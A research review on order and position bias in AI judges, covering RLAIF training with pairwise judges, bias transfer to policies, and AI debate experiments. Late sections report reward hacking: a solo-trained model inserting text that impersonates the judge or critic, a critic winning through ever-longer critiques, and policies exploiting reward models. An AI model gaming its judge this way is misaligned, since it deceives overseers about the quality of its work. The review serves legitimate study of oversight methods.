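Some developers have a judge assess answers while the policy trains, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues used an early version of this method. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent pairwise version, used to train an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. For each request, a language model acts as the judge and compares the policy's answer with a stored answer, called the anchor. The judge chooses one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which become rewards from 0 to 1.

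The policy's answers to a given request all appear in the same slot, which Reflection AI says cancels position bias within each GRPO group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, and this removes the slot's general advantage because every answer gets the same offset. But the offset also changes how strongly the reward responds to quality, and subtracting an average doesn't undo that.

If the policy's answer is in the favoured slot, its chance p of beating the anchor is σ(d + b). The slope of this curve, p(1 − p), is how much the chance rises per unit of quality. When the two answers are equally good, an unbiased judge has p = 50% and a slope of 0.25, while a judge with b = 2 has p = 88% and a slope of about 0.105. The table gives the biased judge's slopes when the policy's answer is worse than the anchor, equal to it or better.

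| Policy's answer | Unbiased judge | Policy in favoured slot | Policy in other slot | Probabilities averaged over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse by 2 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.018 | 0.134 |
| Equal | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Better by 2 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.134 |

The slope between equal answers is 0.105 in each order, so averaging the probabilities over both orders leaves it unchanged. Averaging the log-odds would restore the slope to 0.25, but requires trustworthy probabilities. Reflection AI tried rewards based on the judge's internal preference values and found that they saturated, giving nearly the maximum reward for slight or nonexistent improvements. Scoring answers separately didn't work well either, because it compressed each group's scores into about a quarter of the reward range.

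The table also shows that fixing the policy's slot has the same effect as changing the anchor. In the favoured slot, the policy in effect competes with an anchor that is worse by 2, and in the other slot with one that is better by 2. In Reflection AI's runs, rewards were close to the maximum from the start when anchors were too easy, and by the end of training when anchors came from mid-sized models. A judge with a large offset could cause the same problem on every request where the policy has the favoured slot. Reflection AI doesn't report its judge's offset or test other ways of assigning slots, so it is unclear whether this happened.

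GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, and a biased judge can make such groups more common. The effect is easiest to see when the judge returns only a win or a loss. With groups of eight answers that are all about as good as the anchor, all eight would get the same reward about 1% of the time with an unbiased judge, 36% with an offset of 2, and 93% with an offset of 4.7, the size that *BayesJudge* estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries.

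Fixing the slot is still better than drawing it separately for each answer in a group, because separate draws can let one answer beat another just by getting the better slot. With an offset of 2 and answers close to the anchor, a fixed slot requires about 2.4 times as many win-or-loss verdicts as an unbiased judge would, while separate draws require about 5.7 times as many. Xu and colleagues say that their shuffled order also reduces position bias in the policy, but they don't test this separately.

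Reducing the offset in the judge itself does restore the slope. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) tries to reduce the offset by putting both orders of each pair in the same training batch and penalising the reward model when its two judgments don't mirror each other. Jia and colleagues trained a pairwise reward model that also became more balanced on average, without such a penalty.

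An appendix to *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) contains the closest thing to a direct observation of order bias affecting a policy. The researchers trained a pairwise preference model on answers in random order, but some position bias remained. They report that reinforcement learning "can easily exploit" this bias and that this led to unintended behaviour. To prevent it, they ran the model in both orders and used the sign of the difference between the two scores. They give no measurements and don't describe the behaviour.

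A policy that can't choose its slot might still exploit a judge's slot preference if the effect of order on the score varies from pair to pair. A constant effect would help all the policy's answers equally. But if the effect varies and the policy's answer always has the favoured slot, training rewards any answer that makes the effect larger, perhaps one so confusing that the judge falls back on position. Scoring each pair in both orders and subtracting one score from the other removes that incentive.

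### A framing bias that the policy can satisfy

A framing bias is easier for a policy to learn than an order bias because it depends on the answer's text. If the judge's instructions happen to favour long answers, for example, the policy can earn more reward by writing longer ones.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this distinction. A policy can learn a preference that all annotators share for some feature of an answer, but not the differences between individual annotators, because it has no information about who voted. Similarly, the policy can't learn to favour a slot, because it doesn't know which slot its answer will occupy, but it can learn to favour a feature of the text that tended to accompany one.

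Ferrara and colleagues also measured how much a shared bias changes a policy. They signed each answer in a preference dataset with a first name that signals gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds towards women's names and the same towards names associated with Black people. A bias of that size gives the favoured signature 73% of the votes when the two answers are equally good.

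Before DPO, the policies signed with each group of names about half the time. Afterwards, they signed with women's names 96% to 97% of the time and names associated with Black people about 99% of the time. In log-odds, the bias towards women's names grew from about 1 in the votes to about 3.3 in the policy. Dividing the reward by λ amplifies the bias whenever λ is below 1, and it amplifies real quality differences in the same way.

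Ferrara and colleagues then added parameters to the DPO loss that could account for the annotators' preference for the names, so that the policy didn't have to. This removed 81% to 95% of the shift. The votes alone don't show whether a shared preference is a bias, so by default the method keeps the starting model's rate. The method would suit an order offset better, because the labels determine the offset's size if the order is random and the dataset records it.

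With real annotators, the results were less uniform. In the MultiPref dataset, annotators favoured longer answers and answers with formatting about equally, by 0.99 and 0.98 in log-odds. DPO increased the length of the smaller policy's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and the larger policy's from 310 to 378. But it barely changed how often they used formatting. The smaller policy went from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. The size of a bias in the labels therefore doesn't determine how much the policy's behaviour changes.

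*BiasReducer* (2026) tests a different step, from reward model to policy, by editing a reward model. Policies trained with the edited model were less wordy and less sycophantic than those trained with the original, and they maintained the quality of their answers. The training method was the same for both, so this is good evidence that these biases pass from reward models to policies.

All of these experiments concern preferences for features of answers, whatever caused those preferences. A preference created by the wording of a question should behave the same way once it is in the labels, but this is an inference. Gondara and colleagues couldn't detect a difference between models trained on selections from different judging formats, which is one reason for caution.

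### Noisy, filtered and corrected labels

If random order mostly adds noise, policies should tolerate a lot of it. The earlier results from Lee and colleagues fit this, since a policy trained on labels from their smallest and most order-biased judge was almost as good as one trained on labels from their largest. The judges also differed in ability, so the small gap between the policies isn't a measure of order bias.

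Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue more generally that training tolerates random label errors but learns systematic ones. In their example, a shared bias moves the preference for one answer from 50% to 53%. With λ at 0.25, the policy in the earlier calculation would turn that 53% into 62%. They cite research on other kinds of neural networks and don't train a policy, so they leave open how much random noise a policy can tolerate.

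Two studies of filtering suggest that cleaner labels help, though neither filters by order. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports an improvement from dropping labels that an independent reward model disagreed with, which made up 20% to 30% of the labels in four popular DPO datasets. The reward model also makes mistakes, so some of the removed labels may have been right. Order bias may not have caused many of the disagreements, since at least one of the datasets, HelpSteer, derived its labels from average ratings instead of pairwise choices.

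*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* removed the pairs with the least certain labels before running DPO. The policy improved modestly on a benchmark of hard requests and in length-adjusted win rate, but its unadjusted win rate fell slightly. A filter's benefit can therefore depend on whether the evaluation corrects for length.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, filter people instead of pairs. They give users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and assume that a user prefers the stronger model's answer with probability

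½ + η(p − ½)

p is the share of all people who would prefer a given option, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who chooses carefully. Estimating η from each user's past choices and keeping only the labels from attentive users improved the trained models.

A user who tends to click on one side of the screen would look inattentive by this measure if the order is random. In the earlier example with a margin of 0.5 and an offset of 2, order bias pulled the preference towards one half by a factor of 0.44, just as an η of 0.44 would. However, the factor for order bias rises to 0.80 when the margin is 3, while η is the same for every pair. Still, the filter would probably remove such users, so its success is indirect evidence that removing strongly order-biased labels could help. But if the stronger model's answer always appeared on the left,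 a user who always clicked left would seem perfectly attentive.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep all the AI labels and correct the training loss with a smaller set of human labels. They have the AI judge label the human-labelled set too, calculate how much the DPO loss on that set changes when the AI's labels replace the human ones, and subtract that change from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. A weighting step adjusts for differences between the answers in the two sets. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that human labels would have produced, so in principle the method corrects both the shrinkage from random order and a framing bias.

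In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, the corrected policies came close to policies trained entirely on clean labels, although some of those tests used models in place of people. Xia and colleagues mention position bias as one reason for the method but don't measure its contribution. The correction also depends on both sets being presented to the judge in the same way. If one source always came first in the large set and the order was random in the human set, the correction would miss most of the advantage that source gained from coming first.

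### Preferences that pass through a judge's scores

A policy can pick up a judge's preference even when the answers have no visible connection to that preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two small models write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been given a favourite animal, either by a prompt such as "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning. It scored each list by how likely the judge itself was to write it. The policy was trained on these scores with GRPO, without access to the judge's prompt. A matching run used a judge with a different favourite animal.

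After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi measured how likely each policy was to name either animal as its favourite. They tried 48 combinations of model, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policies had clearly moved towards their own judge's animal, including some where the lists contained only numbers.

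The effects were small. In a fairly typical case, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the two runs. When the policies wrote answers, the animal they named shifted in only two of the twelve combinations tested this way, and chance could explain both shifts.

Kim and Choi also showed that the difference between the judges' scores caused the transfer, at least in the two combinations they checked. When they trained both policies on the average of the two judges' scores, the policies moved as far from their starting point as before, but the transfer disappeared.

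In a repeat of the experiment, the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some policies then described their own manner as closer to what the judge preferred, but their implied choices changed by at most one percentage point. For animal preferences, no transfer was statistically significant when the judge and the policy were different models. The risk may therefore be greatest when a model acts as the judge in its own training.

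This experiment shows that a stable preference in a judge can reach a policy through scores alone, but it doesn't suggest that a slot preference would. The judge scored one list at a time, so there were no slots. When Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with their ranks, the transfer did not detectably change, so the order of the scores was enough to carry the preference. A favourite animal changes that order because it makes some lists more likely than others. A constant slot bonus adds the same amount to all eight answers and leaves the order unchanged. If slots vary at random within a group, the bonus changes the order, but across many groups it favours no particular kind of answer.

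### Evaluating a policy with a biased judge

A policy can look better than it is when the judge used to evaluate it shares a bias with the judge used to train it. Suppose training makes answers longer but no better, and the evaluating judge adds 1 to the log-odds that the longer answer wins. The new policy would beat the old one 73% of the time, while people with no preference for length would be evenly split.

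*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) evaluates its policies by judging answers in both orders. This doesn't reveal a preference for longer answers, because swapping the order leaves that preference unchanged. In the MultiPref experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, the reward model used for evaluation generally gave higher scores to policies that wrote longer answers. On the larger model, SamPO, a method designed to reduce length bias, produced the longest answers and received the highest score.

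Order bias affects evaluation differently. If the trained policy always has the favoured slot, an offset of 1 gives it a 73% win rate against an equally good opponent. The untrained policy would get the same inflated score from that slot, so running the same comparison before training would expose the error. If the evaluator instead averages verdicts over both orders, the shrinkage described earlier makes real improvements look smaller.

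Order can also hide what a policy has learned. Kim and Choi asked their policies to choose between two animals in both orders, but swapping the order changed the answer so often that they couldn't use this test to compare individual pairs of runs in the main experiment.

Fresh human judgments are the best protection, because people may not share a bias that two AI judges have in common. Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new human ratings of its latest policy versions' answers to 200 to 300 requests. Raters cared most about coverage in early versions, but gave more weight to staying focused as the policy improved. A judge calibrated only on the early answers would have kept rewarding the policy for covering more.

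In the first version of Reflection AI's training recipe, the policy's evaluation scores peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, which shows why such checks matter. For the final model, the AI judge predicted a 56.5% win rate against a competitor, GLM 5.2, and human raters gave it 56.3%. If the human figure comes from a batch of 200 to 300 requests, its margin of error is about six points, so the near-exact match is partly luck. The match still makes a large shared bias in that comparison unlikely.

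## How does speaking order affect who wins a debate?

Speaking first helps in some debates and hurts in others. In an experiment with 369 people, judges did better when the side telling the truth opened the debate, while an AI judge in another study favoured whoever spoke second. In both studies, speaking order was correlated with the position the speakers argued for, so some of the apparent effect of order may come from the arguments.

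### What "order" means in a debate

A judge's prompt has to present one debater's text before the other's and one answer before the other. This position in the prompt is the slot, as in any pairwise judgment. The speeches also have a sequence, which determines whether a debater has read the opponent's argument before speaking. One debater may also have the last word, a final speech that the opponent can't answer.

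In a simultaneous debate, each debater writes without seeing the other's speech from that round. Neither can answer the other's final speech, so order affects only where each speech appears on the page. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the opponent's speech before writing. If both sides make the same number of speeches, the second debater also speaks last.

In a simultaneous debate, neither speech in a round depends on the other, so a researcher can show a judge the same debate in both orders. Swapping the speeches in a sequential debate would put replies before the arguments they answer. The researcher can therefore only rerun the debate with the other side opening, and the debaters then write new speeches.

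| What the researcher does | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the speeches of a simultaneous debate | Whose text comes first and whose comes last on the page | Every speech |
| Exchanges the debaters' names or side letters | The labels | Every speech and its place |
| Reruns a sequential debate with the other side opening | Place on the page, who replies to whom, who has the last word, and the speeches themselves | The question and the debaters |

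The earlier model for order bias extends to this case. Suppose side A's case is better by d, the text that comes first on the page gains b, and replying with the last word is worth r to the second speaker. The log-odds that A wins a sequential debate are:

A opens: d + b − r

A speaks second: d − b + r

Rerunning the debate with the other side opening therefore measures only the difference b − r. Swapping the order of the speeches in a simultaneous debate measures b alone, so a researcher who runs both formats with the same judge can work out r.

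The two effects can also cancel, or make one judge look biased in opposite directions. If b is 0.5 and r is 1, the side whose text comes first wins 62% of evenly matched simultaneous debates, but the opening side wins only 38% of evenly matched sequential ones. (Adding the effects like this is a simplification, since a good reply may be worth more against some arguments than others.)

### Two experiments from 2024

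In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran simultaneous three-round debates in which two AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater saw a version of the transcript with its own arguments first, so neither wrote as the second speaker.

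The AI judges showed strong biases, so Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time. With the most persuasive debaters, the judges picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

When the same group judged debates only once, it instead always put the correct answer first. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) report this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, having learned it from the researchers directly. This order can make a judge look much more accurate than it is. The table shows a judge's accuracy under the Bradley-Terry model when the judge scores the correct answer 1 higher than the wrong one.

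| Order offset b | True answer always first | True answer always second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind randomised which answer came first across nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they used both orders, they generated a new debate for the reversed order instead of swapping the existing speeches. This was not a swap test, because a verdict could change if the new speeches were better or worse. A swap test would have been possible for most of their debates, which were simultaneous.

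The study found that judges often had a position bias, and that it was often greater in debate than when the judge answered alone or questioned a single AI that argued for one answer. One possible reason is that a debate gives the judge a persuasive case for each answer, which could make the answers seem more evenly matched and so increase the effect of order. The study doesn't test this.

Using both orders left average accuracy unchanged, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising the order is enough. They are right for estimating accuracy over many debates, because both methods give the same result on average. But randomising doesn't make the verdict on any single debate fair. With an offset of 1 in the table above, the debater with the true answer wins 88% of the time in one order and 50% in the other.

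They also compared sequential with simultaneous debates and again found no significant difference in accuracy. They take this as a sign that any advantage from speaking second is unimportant, but average accuracy is a poor way to detect one. If the true side speaks second half the time, the advantage helps that side in half of the debates and hurts it in the other half. In the table, an offset of 1 changes the chance of a correct verdict by 38 points between the two orders but lowers average accuracy by only four. Counting how often second speakers won would have been a much more sensitive test.

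### Names and side letters

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters were called Alice and Bob. Alice always argued for the first of the two listed answers, and Alice's speech always came before Bob's. A judge's bias toward the name Alice would therefore have looked the same as a bias toward the first slot.

Labels can change which of two finished answers a judge prefers. Renaming the two assistants in a prompt turned Claude-v1's strong preference for the first answer into a mild preference for the second. *CalibraEval* later separated the effects of order and labels by changing the order of the answers and the letters labeling them independently. The same method would work for simultaneous debates, by showing the judge the same speeches with Alice first, with Bob first, and with the names exchanged.

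As with finished answers, averaging over both speaking orders removes a judge's preference for the name "Alice" only if the debaters also swap names, so that whoever speaks first is always called Alice.

Labels are harder to test in sequential debates because the debaters may address each other by name, so a researcher would have to replace the names in the speeches as well as the headings. This is still easier than testing the order of the speeches, which requires a new debate.

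### An AI judge that favoured second speakers

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest advantage for second speakers. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 questions with no agreed right answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Each side made three speeches of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner.

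In the sequential format, each pair of models debated every question twice, switching who spoke first, for 290 debates per pair. If order didn't matter, the second speaker would win about 145 of these, and rarely more than 162. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the second speaker benefits from an extra chance to attack and from giving the final speech, which nobody can refute. The judge may also favour text in the second slot, as all four Claude models did in the survey by Shi and colleagues. The simultaneous debates could separate these explanations, because the same judge read each debate in both orders. But Carro and colleagues average those verdicts and report the judge's lean only for the sequential format.

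A more serious problem is that the opening speaker chose which side to defend. Before each sequential debate, the researchers described a judge whose character clashed with the model's own views, then asked the model to pick a side. The models often abandoned their own view for the one this judge would like, so the second speaker often got the side the models had originally favoured.

The real judge never received the description, and its instructions were to be objective. It also seems to have had strong leanings, since it picked the same side in an average of 86% of the 12 sequential debates on a question, even though the debaters changed. If its leanings resembled the debaters' own, second speakers would often have won because they had the easier side.

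For example, one question is whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a defendant go. Suppose the description is of a corrupt judge, so whichever model opens chooses to defend the bribe. Letting each model open once doesn't balance the comparison, because the second speaker argues against bribery in both debates and would probably win both even if order had no effect.

The paper says that swapping which debater speaks first rules out effects of side assignment. Swapping does prevent a strong debater from gaining by always speaking second, but it doesn't separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of having the more defensible side. Analyzing only debates in which the opener defended its own original view would reduce this problem, and the researchers should already have the data.

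Because every model opened equally often, the bias had little effect on which debaters ranked highest. The researchers rated the models using Elo, a chess rating system that estimates skill from wins and losses. o3 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash swapped the last two places, and their ratings changed by about 25 and 35 points. Against an equal opponent, those changes would shift the win rate by roughly four and five percentage points.

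### First speakers in a group without a judge

In a different kind of debate, where several models discuss a question and then vote, the first speaker can also win because the other speakers change their minds. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the majority of their final answers decided the result.

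The researchers ran ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the strong model speaking either first or last. They then looked at the questions on which the strong and weak models disagreed when answering alone and the group settled on one of those answers. The group chose the strong model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when the strong model spoke first and on 58.8% when it spoke last.

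The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% with the strong model first to 66.4% with it last. The influence figures cover about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift in influence affects roughly 9% of all questions. On their own, the strong models were 21 points more accurate than the weak ones, and all of that lead comes from questions where they disagree. At that rate, moving 9% of questions to the strong model's answer should add about four points of accuracy, but the actual gain was 2.3 points.

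This suggests that order mattered most on questions where the strong model had a smaller advantage, much as order bias affects close pairs most. The influence gap also shrank as the difference in ability between the models grew.

When the strong model spoke last in this experiment, it read two answers from copies of the same weak model before giving its first answer, and the second copy had already seen the first copy's answer. The strong model faced no such majority when it spoke first. The study therefore measures the combined effect of speaking first and not being outnumbered. Placing the strong model between the two weak ones would help separate these effects, but Xu and colleagues tested it only in first and last position.

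A further test suggests that a good part of the effect comes from the strong model giving in to the other debaters. When it spoke last and was prompted to be less agreeable, its answer prevailed 9.6 points more often, nearly half of what it had lost by speaking last. When it was prompted to be more agreeable instead, its answer prevailed 11.1 points less often.

Xu and colleagues contrast their result with a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which the agents produced their views independently and only the placement of those views changed. Views placed later had more influence in that study. Appearing later on the page can therefore help a view, even though being spoken later in a conversation hurts it.

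### 369 people and four detective stories

The main evidence on human judges comes from a Brown University study, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who was responsible for a minor crime, such as the theft of a necklace, without seeing the original detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The two sides took turns speaking, and each made three speeches.

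The judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study was mainly about rhetorical tricks, which one side used in most of the debates. Among the 72 people who read a debate without these tricks, the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%.

Liu and colleagues say that they balanced the speaking order, but they did so only across stories. The true side opened in two stories and spoke second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. Everyone who read about the missing quarterback, for example, read the true side first. The results would therefore look the same whether speaking first helped the true side or the two stories in which it opened were easier to judge.

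The reported p-value, below 0.001, is calculated as if the 369 judges were independent tests of order, but they share only four stories. If order had no effect and the stories differed in difficulty, the true side would open in the two easiest stories by chance one time in six.

The table gives three percentages for each story, based on the study's data. The first is the accuracy of the 242 people who explained their verdict. The second is the accuracy of six AI judges that read all 68 debates while the researchers were preparing the experiment, calculated from their individual verdicts. The third comes from people who read the full stories on a mystery website. It is the culprit's share of the guilty votes that went to either the culprit or the innocent suspect.

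| Story | True side speaks | People right | AI judges right | Website readers' votes for the culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72 | 51 | 84 |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66 | 34 | 53 |
| Leprechaun's trophy | Second | 51 | 71 | 86 |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 29 | 56 | 58 |

Judging by the website votes, the quarterback and trophy stories were about equally easy, and the necklace and briefcase stories were about equally hard. In each pair, the true side spoke first in only one story, and people did much better on that story, by 21 and 37 points. This makes a real order effect more likely than the design alone would suggest.

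The evidence still comes from only two pairs, and the debates don't contain everything in the stories. In the necklace story, the culprit's pointed heels could leave marks in the bedroom carpet. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence like this were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the others were right in 4 of 16. In the trophy and briefcase stories combined, only three judges relied on physical evidence. A single memorable clue could therefore account for much of the difference between the necklace and briefcase stories.

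The AI judges show the opposite pattern. They were right 43% of the time when the true side spoke first and 63% when it spoke second, nearly the reverse of the human figures. The researchers used these verdicts to decide which of the manipulated debates to keep, but the difference also appears in the four debates without tricks, where the AI judges chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts and people chose the first speaker in 71% of theirs.

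The AI judges did better on the trophy and briefcase debates. This makes it less plausible that the true side simply had weaker arguments in those debates, since the AI judges should then have struggled too. But people and AI models may find different arguments convincing, so this doesn't rule out an effect of the stories.

Swapping the order within each story would settle whether speaking order affects who wins. The researchers could have reused their existing debates. They generated every speech from a fixed plan and told the model not to use its opponent's wording, so the speeches would make sense with either side first. If half of the 369 judges had read each order, the margin of error for the overall difference would have been about 10 points, small enough to detect a 22-point gap.

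Such a test should also swap the side letters, because the first speaker was always called Side A. A preference for the letter A would look the same as a preference for the first speaker, and both people and AI models might have such preferences.

Even if order does explain the whole gap, its effect would be smaller in clearer debates. The Brown judges were right only about half the time, so the debates gave them little idea of who was guilty. In log-odds, their results correspond to a margin of about 0.1 for the truth and an offset of about 0.45 for the first speaker. Human judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time. With the same offset at that accuracy, the calculated gap between the two orders is about 9 points, compared with 22 for the Brown judges. The offset may well differ between people and tasks.

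### Why the direction changes

These experiments differ in whether speakers can change sides. In the group discussions, later speakers can adopt an earlier answer, which gives the first speaker an advantage that doesn't exist when each debater has to defend a fixed position. Carro and colleagues forbade debaters from conceding, so an early argument could influence the judge but couldn't win over the opponent.

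The chance to reply also differed. The second speaker in that experiment could read each opposing speech and attack it in reply. In the Brown debates, both sides wrote their rebuttals against a fixed summary of the opponent's case, so speaking second gave no extra information. Most of r in the earlier formula was therefore missing, and there was little to offset any preference people may have for the first speaker.

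The first speaker in the Brown debates had another advantage that many debates wouldn't offer, because the judges hadn't read the story and first learned what happened from the opening speech. The researchers gave each side a preselected set of facts that favoured its case and told it to present them before making any arguments. A judge who accepts the first version as the background may read the second as exceptions to it. The advantage might shrink if judges read a neutral summary first, but no one has tested this with these debates.

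Judges differ even when they read the same debates. Of the six AI judges in the Brown study, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first speaker in 60% of the 68 debates and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 56%. The other four, from Anthropic and OpenAI, chose the first speaker in only 24% to 37%. The study used only four stories, so some of this difference could reflect the judges' opinions about particular suspects. But AI judges also differ in which position they favor when they compare finished answers, so there is little reason to expect them all to favor the same position in debates.

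A developer therefore has to measure the effect of speaking order with the judge and format they intend to use. For simultaneous debates, judging the same speeches in both orders is enough to measure the slot effect. For sequential debates, each debater should defend each answer once as the opener and once as the second speaker. That takes four debates per question for each pair of debaters, twice as many as Carro and colleagues ran, but it separates the effect of speaking order from the strength of the debater or the answer.

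## What do order-sensitive judges teach debaters in training?

Debaters can't change the speaking order, so a judge that gives the last speaker a fixed advantage doesn't by itself teach them to argue badly. The advantage does harm when it is so large that one side wins nearly every debate, because good and bad arguments from the same side then earn nearly the same reward. Speaking last also lets a debater make claims that the opponent has no chance to answer, and training can reward that.

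In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two agents debate. The agents take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the agent that was more truthful and useful, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Several recent experiments use a simpler sequence in which the critic always speaks last: a generator proposes a solution, the critic responds, and an AI judge decides whether the solution is correct.

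### When a role's advantage cancels

Let d be the log-odds that the judge would accept the solution if speaking order had no effect, and let c be the critic's advantage from speaking last. The generator wins with probability σ(d − c), and the critic wins otherwise. Because the speaking order never changes, c combines the effect of the critic's slot with the effect of having the last word.

If the judge's bias lowers every solution's reward by the same amount, the penalty cancels when training compares the generator's solutions only with each other, as it does with a fixed slot in ordinary AI feedback. If training instead compares both roles with one shared average reward, most solutions score below it and most critiques score above it. These errors shift every response in a role equally, so they average out over many samples, but they make training noisier.

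That noise can disrupt training. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on games such as noughts and crosses, where the first player has an advantage, and kept a separate average reward for each role. Without separate averages, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps. The rules decided who won these games, so the experiment concerns role advantages in general, not biased judges.

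Even with separate averages, the rewards differ by less than they would under an unbiased judge. The table shows two solutions, one better by 1 (d = 0.5 and d = −0.5). Each reward is the generator's chance of winning.

| Critic's advantage c | Reward, better solution | Reward, weaker solution | Difference | Better solution loses all of eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | under 1% |
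| 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 92% |

The better solution always has the higher expected reward, but when c is large, noise easily hides the difference. The critic has the same problem, because a sharp critique and an empty one both win almost every time.

All of this assumes that c is the same whatever the critic writes. If having the last word helps a critic who invents an error more than it helps one who points out a real error, the advantage varies with the text, and training will reward inventing errors.

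### The Google DeepMind experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported the most detailed test of debate as a training signal. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the trained model could at the start.

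One model played both Alice, the generator, and Bob, the critic, using different prompts. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob responded to it. Each could reason privately first, but the judge and the opponent saw only the final text. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share, before any penalties for length or formatting.

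The researchers compared four arrangements:

- Alice alone, with the AI judge.
- Alice, then Bob.
- Alice, then Bob, then a rebuttal by Alice.
- Alice alone, with rewards from checking her answer against the known one.

The last arrangement estimates how well training could go with a perfect judge. The others used the known answers only to measure progress. The main comparison left out the rebuttal.

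| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, AI judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, AI judge | 4 | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, verified answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and verified answers. The paper estimates a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

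After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell when she trained alone, even as her rewards kept rising, but it held steady under debate. On her own, she learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. A developer without known answers to check against couldn't tell when to stop such a run.

The critic may not be the only reason the debate runs took longer to exploit the judge. They also used a learning rate a quarter as high as the runs without Bob, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The three runs without Bob differed only in their random seed, so they didn't test the effect of slower training. It could explain part of the delay, though it is less likely to explain the higher peak.

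A constant advantage for Bob may have largely cancelled out in training. For each problem, the training procedure picked one turn, fixed everything before it and sampled several versions of that turn. These versions share a role and a context, so comparing their rewards would remove any constant advantage. But the training algorithm is proprietary, so it's unclear whether the algorithm makes this comparison.

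Averaging the eight votes doesn't remove an order effect, because the judge reads the same transcript in the same order each time. If order lowers Alice's chance of winning each vote from 62% to 38%, the average of eight votes is typically within about 17 percentage points of 38%, and the average of 800 is within about two.

### How the critic won by writing more

In early runs without word limits, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (the paper has the same title). Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones prevented this, although Bob still occasionally dominated at 150 words.

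A debater can discover a judge's bias and use it to increase its own advantage, and an opponent doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Bob spoke last both with and without the limits, so the collapse doesn't measure order bias. He no longer won nearly every time once his critiques were short, which shows that speaking last wasn't enough on its own to make this judge reject almost everything. It may still have added to the effect of length, for example if a long speech influences the judge more when it comes last.

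Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute Bob's advantage to seeing Alice's solution first and adapting his critique to it. Because this advantage comes from information, Bob would keep it even if the judge had no preference for either position on the page.

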